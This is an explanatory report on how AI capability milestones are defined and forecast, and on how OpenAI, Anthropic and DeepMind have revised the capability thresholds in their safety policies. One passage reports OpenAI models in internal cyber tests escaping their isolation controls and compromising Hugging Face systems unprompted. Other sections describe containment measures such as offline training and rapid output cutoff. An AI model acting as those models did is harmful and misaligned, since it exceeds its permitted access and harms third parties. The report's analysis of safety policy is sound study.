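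| November 2023 | 2027 | AI able to automate 99% of fully remote jobs |

The line on the graph drops by 20 years during 2020, when the milestone changes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That point could come before AI can do every job, so some of the drop may come from the change in milestone. The first two medians are also guesses based on a single probability. The group explains all this under the graph, but anyone who copies only the graph leaves the explanation out.

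In January 2026, several newspapers exaggerated how far Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast by comparing 2027, which had been his single most likely year, with a new median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had explained at the scenario's launch that his median was already 2028.

### Cotra's move to self-sufficient AI

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra forecast transformative AI by estimating how much computing it would take to train something like a human brain. Her "biological anchors" report gave a median date of 2050. In its history of forecasting methods, the AI Futures Project calls this a prediction of AGI and mentions only in a footnote that the milestone was transformative AI.

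*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, January 2026) proposes a more specific milestone, a population of AIs that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. Cotra considers this plausible within five to ten years. The essay responds to claims that "we have AGI already", which Cotra rejects and considers unproductive to argue about. The new milestone leaves less room for argument, since today's models would clearly stop running if nobody maintained the power stations.

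Self-sufficiency also makes physical work part of the milestone again, because the AIs would need to mine materials and make chips. They could be worse than people at every one of these jobs and still qualify, as long as they kept the whole system going.

Cotra's two forecasts can't show how far Cotra's view has moved, because the first gives a median of 2050 and the second only calls a milestone "plausible within ten years". Someone with a median of 2050 in 2020 could also have thought 2035 plausible. If the early 2030s were Cotra's new median, the change in opinion would probably be larger than the difference in dates, since the new milestone is probably harder than the old one.

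Toner agrees that people should describe vivid, concrete milestones, and suggests "superintelligence" for anyone who needs a single term. The word is still vague, but it clearly means something beyond today's AI. People used it in different ways that November, though, so it already seems to be starting to have the same problem as "AGI".

### Targets that don't move

If forecasters were surprised only because definitions kept changing, they should have predicted fixed targets well. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) checked 18 months of forecasts, including many from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems with checkable answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

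| Target | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualized revenue | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
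| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Revenue is the best check because forecasters can't redefine a billion dollars afterwards. It doesn't measure ability directly, but forecasters underestimated it too. These results show that much of the recent surprise reflects real progress rather than changed milestones.

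Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts on the first two targets were higher than most but still far too low. One reason was that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

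"Almost everyone" slightly overstates it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same group was about right on an AI research test and 20 percentage points too low on a hacking test. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. AI progress was surprising mainly in fields such as mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, so it gives much less reason to bring forward a date for AI that can do every job.

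Even a fixed target is useful only if forecasters accept the result. In August the AI Futures Project checked the predictions in *AI 2027* and found that the largest error was in how prominent AI would be in an opinion survey. The group wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure, since AI did seem more prominent than a year before. A reader replied that the prediction was wrong about AI's actual prominence as well as the survey result, and trusted the survey more than the group's impressions. The group conceded that, without other evidence, people should trust the measure it had chosen in advance.

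The group estimated in the same review that events were moving 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario, up from about 65% in April. It had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, which may explain part of the increase.

### Patel and Erdil

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the researcher Ege Erdil forecast different milestones, so the ten-year gap between their dates doesn't measure how much they disagree. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, from the same month, Erdil gives a median of 2040 for full automation.

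| Milestone | Patel | Erdil |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best AI researchers | Within a couple of years | No date |
| AI matches or beats the best experts | By 2030, in every field | About a 20% chance before 2029, through an intelligence explosion |
| Full automation | No date | Median of 2040 |

The closest match is the milestone about experts, but even there Erdil gives a 20% chance before 2029, while Patel gives a date, expecting AI to match the best experts by 2030. Patel could expect that and still give only a 40% chance before 2029, which would put the two just 20 percentage points apart. The gap might be even smaller, because Erdil's 20% covers only one route to such an AI.

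Some of the disagreement would probably remain even if the forecasts were better matched. Progress in mathematics was a major reason for Patel's change of mind, so Patel seems to expect it to carry over to other fields. In an earlier interview, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which needed changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower. If the comparison is right, AI could match the best researchers long before it can do everyone's job. This is close to Tadepalli's objection, and choosing a different definition won't settle it.

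The Limitless Podcast reports that Patel once gave "AGI" a 60% chance by 2040, and the title of an older interview with Erdil put "AGI" 30 years away. Neither figure comes with a definition of "AGI", so it isn't clear how far either forecaster's view has moved.

### Stating a milestone

Forecasters should date each definition, state their assumptions, and say which statistic they are reporting. "SAR in 2027" could be a mode or a median, and it may or may not assume a slowdown. "SAR as defined in November 2026, median date, assuming no deliberate slowdown" is clumsier, but people could still score it in 2030.

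Forecasters should also keep the old question open when they add a new one. The AI Futures Project did this when it ran its new model on the old milestone, superhuman coder (SC). Without that run, no one could tell that five years of the delay in its forecast did not come from the switch to automated coder (AC). An old milestone may eventually become uninteresting, but updating one extra date takes little work.

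Forecasting several milestones helps show where forecasters disagree. If Patel and Erdil each gave dates for SAR, TED-AI and full automation, we could see whether they differ about AI research or about what happens after it. But a forecaster with six milestones can later point to whichever forecast came true. Naming the main milestone in advance would prevent this, provided the forecaster also keeps reporting the other forecasts when they turn out wrong.

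## How thresholds enter risk forecasts and company safety policies

Forecasts of harm from AI are usually based on forecasts of what AI will be able to do, so they also depend on capability thresholds. AI companies use thresholds in their safety policies to trigger stronger protections, and they have rewritten many of those thresholds since 2023.

### Multiplying the right numbers

The chance that AI crosses a threshold and harm follows is

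*risk = chance of crossing × chance of harm if AI crosses*

Both numbers have to use the same threshold. An invented forecaster might give these estimates:

| Threshold | Chance AI crosses it by 2035 | Chance of harm if it does | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do all remote work | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| AI can do all work | 30% | 12% | 3.6% |

AI that can do all work is more dangerous but less likely to arrive in time, so the two risks come out nearly equal. If people call both thresholds "AGI", they may multiply the chance of crossing one by the chance of harm given the other, which gives 9.6% (80% × 12%) or 1.5% (30% × 5%). The first result is more than six times the second, even though all four inputs came from the same person. The mistake is easy to make when the numbers come from different sources, such as a date from a forecaster who means remote work and a chance of disaster from a survey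 about machines that can do everything.

The two risks can't be added, because AI that can do all work can also do all remote work. If both count harm over the same period, 3.6 of the 4 percentage points come from futures in which AI can do all work. The other 0.4 points come from futures in which it can do all remote work but not all other work. Those futures have a 50% chance, so the forecast implies a 0.8% chance of harm in them. A forecaster who finds that too low should change one of the original numbers.

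The product also leaves out harm in futures where AI never crosses the threshold. The full sum is

*total risk = P × h + (1 − P) × k*

where *P* is the chance of crossing, *h* is the chance of harm if AI crosses, and *k* is the chance of harm if it doesn't. Suppose *k* is 1% for the remote-work threshold. Total risk is then 4% + 20% × 1%, or 4.2%. With the all-work threshold the total has to be the same 4.2%, made up of 3.6% after crossing and 0.6% without it. A new definition moves risk from one part of the sum to the other. If it also changes the total, someone has made a mistake.

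AI models have already caused harm without reaching a general capability threshold. OpenAI describes one case in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. During internal cybersecurity tests, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to target it. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it didn't require AGI under any of the stricter definitions.

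"Harm" also needs a definition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The company's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. OpenAI acknowledges in the second framework that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. The chance of harm could easily be 5% by one definition and well under 1% by the other.

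### What surveys ask about risk

Most surveys about AI risk set the bar for harm far higher, at human extinction or something comparable, but they differ in whether they name an AI milestone. In one question of their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues told researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point and asked how good or bad its long-run effects would be. In other questions, they asked about "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems" and left respondents to imagine them. The Forecasting Research Institute also specified no level of AI in its 2022 tournament on existential risk.

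| Question | Milestone assumed | Deadline | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI's effects are extremely bad, such as human extinction | HLMI exists | None | 5% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | None | 5% |
| The same | None | 100 years | 5% |
| Inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | "Advanced" AI, undefined | None | 10% |
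| AI causes human extinction (2022 tournament) | None | 2100 | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% |
| AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years (2022 tournament) | None | 2100 | Superforecasters 2.1%, AI experts 12% |

Only the first row can serve as the "chance of harm if AI crosses". A person who gives HLMI a 60% chance this century could multiply that by 5% and get 3%. Doing the same with the second row would discount the risk twice, because respondents had already allowed for the chance that AI might never reach HLMI.

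The answers don't fit together well. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered each version, as with the questions about tasks and occupations. The explanation may also be similar, which is that describing how something could happen makes it easier to imagine. Adding a 100-year deadline did not change the median.

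The choice of average also affects the reported estimate. A minority of researchers gave very high answers, which raised the means for the four survey questions to between 9% and 19%. A journalist could accurately report the typical researcher's estimate as 5% or the average estimate as 19%.

### Which harms need hands

Many definitions of AGI leave out physical work, mostly because robots lag behind. That exclusion affects some risks much more than others.

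| Harm | Physical steps | Who could take them |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | None | No one needed |
| AI rapidly improving AI | None at first, then more chips and power | Existing staff and suppliers |
| Biological attack | Laboratory work | A person with AI's help, or automated equipment |
| Nuclear attack | Getting fissile material and special equipment | Probably a state |
| AI keeping power without people | Running mines, factories and power stations | Robots |

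For the first two, a remote-work threshold is more useful, though it may be too high, since an AI could be very good at hacking but bad at tax law. Suppose the chance of a disastrous cyberattack is 3% once AI can do all remote work, and robots don't affect it. The estimated risk is then 2.4% with the remote-work threshold (80% × 3%) but only 0.9% with the all-work threshold (30% × 3%), although the danger is the same. The 1.5-point difference comes from futures in which AI can do all remote work but not all other work.

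Biological risk falls in between. A person can do the physical work, so companies ask how much a model would help a beginner rather than whether it could work in a laboratory by itself. But the person still has to succeed at the physical steps, so the risk doesn't depend on knowledge alone. Nuclear weapons are even harder to build. When OpenAI stopped treating them as one of its main risk categories in 2025, it cited "significant physical barriers" such as access to fissile material, and noted that much of the relevant information is classified.

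Remote-work definitions fit the last row worst. To do without people, AIs would need capabilities close to those of Cotra's self-sufficient AI, which can mine materials and make chips. They might persuade or pay people to do this work for a long time, so robots aren't strictly necessary for AI to gain power. But a forecast that AI will do all remote work by 2030 is weak evidence about when people would become dispensable.

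### Thresholds as triggers

Company safety policies set thresholds for particular dangers and avoid the word "AGI" in their triggers. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, and laws in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who worked with METR on the original idea, describes the main goal as creating "forcing functions". If a company has promised not to train a model with some dangerous ability until certain protections are ready, its staff have a reason to finish those protections quickly. That reason is much weaker if the company can move the threshold whenever a model gets close.

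### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in each kind of risk. The April 2025 version kept only High and Critical and reworded their definitions. A "zero-day" in the table is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't know about.

| Threshold | December 2023 | April 2025 | Duty from April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
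| AI research, High | Does novel tasks that are a significant step toward self-improvement | Is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls |
| AI research, Critical | Does AI research fully autonomously, such as finding a twofold efficiency gain | Is a superhuman research scientist, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | Halt development until safeguards are specified |
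| Biological, High | Helps anyone with basic training create a threat, or an expert develop a new one | Helps novices with basic training create a known threat, compared with 2021 tools | Security controls, and misuse safeguards before release |
| Biological, Critical | Helps anyone at all create a known threat, helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or does the whole process itself | Only the last two | Halt development until safeguards are specified |
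| Cyber, High | Develops valuable attacks on hardened targets, or carries out a detailed plan of attack | Automates attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | As for biological, plus safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal use |
| Cyber, Critical | Develops zero-days "across all software projects", or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | Develops zero-days in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or the same alternative | Halt development until safeguards are specified |

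These revisions made some thresholds easier to reach and others harder. The Critical threshold for cyber ability became easier to reach, since "many" important systems is a much smaller requirement than all software. The Critical threshold for AI research became harder to reach, judging by the examples, because one efficiency gain is a far smaller achievement than months of fivefold progress. OpenAI also removed a model's ability to survive and copy itself without permission from this category and set it aside for further study. A model that could help a person with no training make a known biological weapon would have been Critical in 2023 but only High in 2025.

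OpenAI gave mostly general reasons, such as experience with earlier models and clearer ideas about which risks to prioritize. It was more specific about self-improvement, which it separated from other kinds of autonomy because a rapid acceleration would be hard to track. It dropped persuasion because, it said, the risk didn't fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz was unconvinced because the 2023 version had defined Critical persuasion as AI that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. He also regretted the loss of the low and medium levels, which had triggered no action but had let outsiders see how a model was progressing.

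In 2023 OpenAI promised to release a model only if safeguards brought its risk down to medium, and to keep developing it only if they brought it down to high. Since 2025 it has had to judge that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which gives it more discretion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet decided what it would do about a model that reached the Critical threshold.

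### A model reaches Critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported that it had paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The Hugging Face incident was part of the reason.

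By September 1 the company had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. The testers then built a newer test in case it had seen the answers, and during that test Astra found two zero-days, which are flaws nobody had known about. Experts also watched it use zero-days to break into a hardened browser and take over a hardened operating system. OpenAI released the model two days later with extra monitoring (*Safety overview*, 2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

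OpenAI did not change the threshold in this case; it applied the April 2025 wording of Critical to Astra. Under the 2023 wording, it would have been less clear whether Astra qualified, because breaking into a browser and an operating system doesn't show that a model can do the same "across all software projects". Astra might still have met the alternative criterion about new kinds of attack.

What OpenAI had to do at the Critical threshold was less settled than the threshold itself. In 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. On August 18 it was still promising a revision, and it released Astra 16 days later. It did slow down and work out demanding safeguards, but it did so after seeing the model, when it also had a product to launch. How much a promise to "halt until we have specified safeguards" restricts a company depends on the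 safeguards it later specifies.

OpenAI has since put more weight on protections that apply whether or not a model has crossed a capability threshold. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, it argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out protections for three stages, which are research, use inside the company, and release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that OpenAI trains its models without internet access, automatically stops training if a model gets online, and can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Rules like these are harder to escape by rewording a threshold, though someone must still decide which models count as "frontier".

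### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic has revised its policy more often. The changes in the table come mostly from the history of versions published by Anthropic (2026).

| Date | Change to thresholds | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | New capability thresholds | A more flexible approach |
| March 2025 | Splits AI research into automating entry-level work and dramatically speeding up progress, and adds help for state weapons programs | To clarify which abilities need stronger safeguards |
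| February 2026 | Defines the speedup as two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year | Part of a complete rewrite |
| April 2026 | Specifies that progress has to double, not researchers' productivity | Readers found the wording unclear |
| May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | To "better track the threat model of concern" |

The October 2024 version of the policy, announced in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, retained a promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under an earlier version, Anthropic could deploy a model only if it was far enough from the thresholds or already had the stronger protections.

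The February 2026 rewrite weakened that link. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations alone. It argues that if one careful company stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI thought it was better, on balance, for Anthropic to be honest about this than to retain promises it wouldn't keep.

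The July version has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The first covers models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. The second covers models that could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons. Both call for protections at least as strong as those Anthropic already has, and the second extends them to more uses. The July version has no separate cyber threshold, so a model with Astra's hacking ability would not automatically trigger anything comparable to OpenAI's Critical level.

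Anthropic considers its threshold for AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has probably doubled the rate of progress. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If models normally improve each year by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing, doubling the rate would make a year's improvement equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

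This makes the threshold very sensitive to the baseline. In February the baseline was progress from 2018 to 2024. In July Anthropic required progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate it had seen without much help from AI. Suppose the 2018 to 2024 rate was ninefold a year but the fastest sustained rate was 15-fold. The threshold then rises from 81-fold to 225-fold, and a year of 100-fold progress would meet the February definition but not the July one. The newer baseline better isolates AI's contribution, because spending could also have sped up progress.

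On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects.

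METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already. Using the same definition of a threshold, a company can ask whether a model has clearly crossed it, whether it can rule out a crossing, or whether it expects one soon. The answers to these questions can change months apart. OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August because it could not rule out a crossing.

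The consequences were also milder than they would be at OpenAI's Critical level. Anthropic's plans for this threshold include ambitious security research, detailed logs of all important AI development, alignment tests and a risk report with outside review, but they don't include a halt.

### The same danger, different bars

Anthropic and OpenAI both set a threshold for when AI speeds up AI research dangerously, but Anthropic's is a twofold speedup and OpenAI's Critical level is a fivefold one. A threefold speedup would pass Anthropic's threshold but could still fall short of OpenAI's, unless OpenAI also had a superhuman AI research scientist, which would meet the Critical level on its own.

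Whether OpenAI has reached its lower threshold, High, is harder to judge. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in September 2026 that its AI agents did three days' work for every day its researchers did. Taken literally, that is three assistants per researcher, and High requires the equivalent of only one. But a day of an agent's work may be worth less than a day of a strong engineer's, and agents that repeat one another's mistakes contribute less than the same number of human colleagues would.

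Google DeepMind also changed the number in its Frontier Safety Framework. The first version, in May 2024, gave a threefold speedup in algorithmic progress as an example of dangerous acceleration. The February 2025 version gave a twofold speedup in AI progress compared with 2020–2024. The lower number isn't necessarily easier to reach, because AI progress also depends on computing power. Later that year, DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, a few months after OpenAI had dropped its persuasion threshold. DeepMind's biological and cyber thresholds broadly depend on how much a model would help someone cause mass casualties or carry out serious attacks.

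### Learning, or moving the bar

On a generous reading, companies revised their thresholds because they learned what the dangers look like. OpenAI warned in 2023 that its levels were "speculative" and would change with research, and nobody could have written a good threshold for automated AI research before any existed. Some revisions clearly fit this reading. For example, requiring "all software projects" was strange because a hacker needs only the important ones to cause a catastrophe, and lowering that requirement made OpenAI's duties apply sooner.

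The less generous reading is that companies raised their thresholds when their models got close to them. The timing of Anthropic's rewrite is the best evidence for this. On February 10, 2026, the company wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the policy. The new AI research threshold was much higher, requiring a dramatic speedup or, in the July wording, the replacement of the company's whole research staff.

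However, the most relevant duty survived the policy rewrite. Crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to argue that it had dealt with the risks from misaligned models. It had already promised sabotage risk reports for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and the new policy has a separate, lower threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. The company did give up its broader commitment to act regardless of what its competitors did. It also comes close to admitting that the rewrite left a gap when it suggests that adding earlier, easier-to-measure thresholds for AI research may be sensible.

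The timing of a threshold change isn't enough to show that the change is suspect, because people learn most about a threshold as they approach it. OpenAI reworded its biological thresholds in April 2025, and Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) notes that ChatGPT Agent rated High in July. The model still met the reworded threshold, which makes the three-month gap less suspicious. Similarly, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that its models' scores on one kind of hacking test rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025, and the company responded by planning as if every new model might rate High.

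Companies could do more to show whether changing a threshold let them avoid any requirements. The most useful evidence would be an assessment of the newest model under both the old and new wording. For example, Anthropic could publish whether Mythos 5.2 can do an entry-level researcher's job. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to both the AI research and the new-weapons thresholds, which is a start, but outsiders also need test results to judge what the changes did.

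Dated drafts would also help show why a company changed a threshold. A revision proposed before the worrying results came in is more likely to reflect a real flaw in the old threshold, just as an objection to an AI test is more convincing if someone made it before a machine passed. It would also help to know how much a company gave up to keep a threshold in place. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development when it could have tried to reword its Critical threshold, and that delay is stronger evidence than the company's explanation of its 2025 changes.

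A declaration that a model has crossed a threshold may not be honest either. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026) passes on a warning that a filing to investors is both disclosure and marketing, and a company about to sell shares may be happy to tell buyers that its AI is speeding up its own development. The same briefing notes that Anthropic may rewrite its policy again. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes the next document to watch, a framework on how fast AI development should go. Anthropic has already declared its AI research threshold met, so if the threshold's wording changes in 2027, outsiders will at least have a dated declaration to compare it with.
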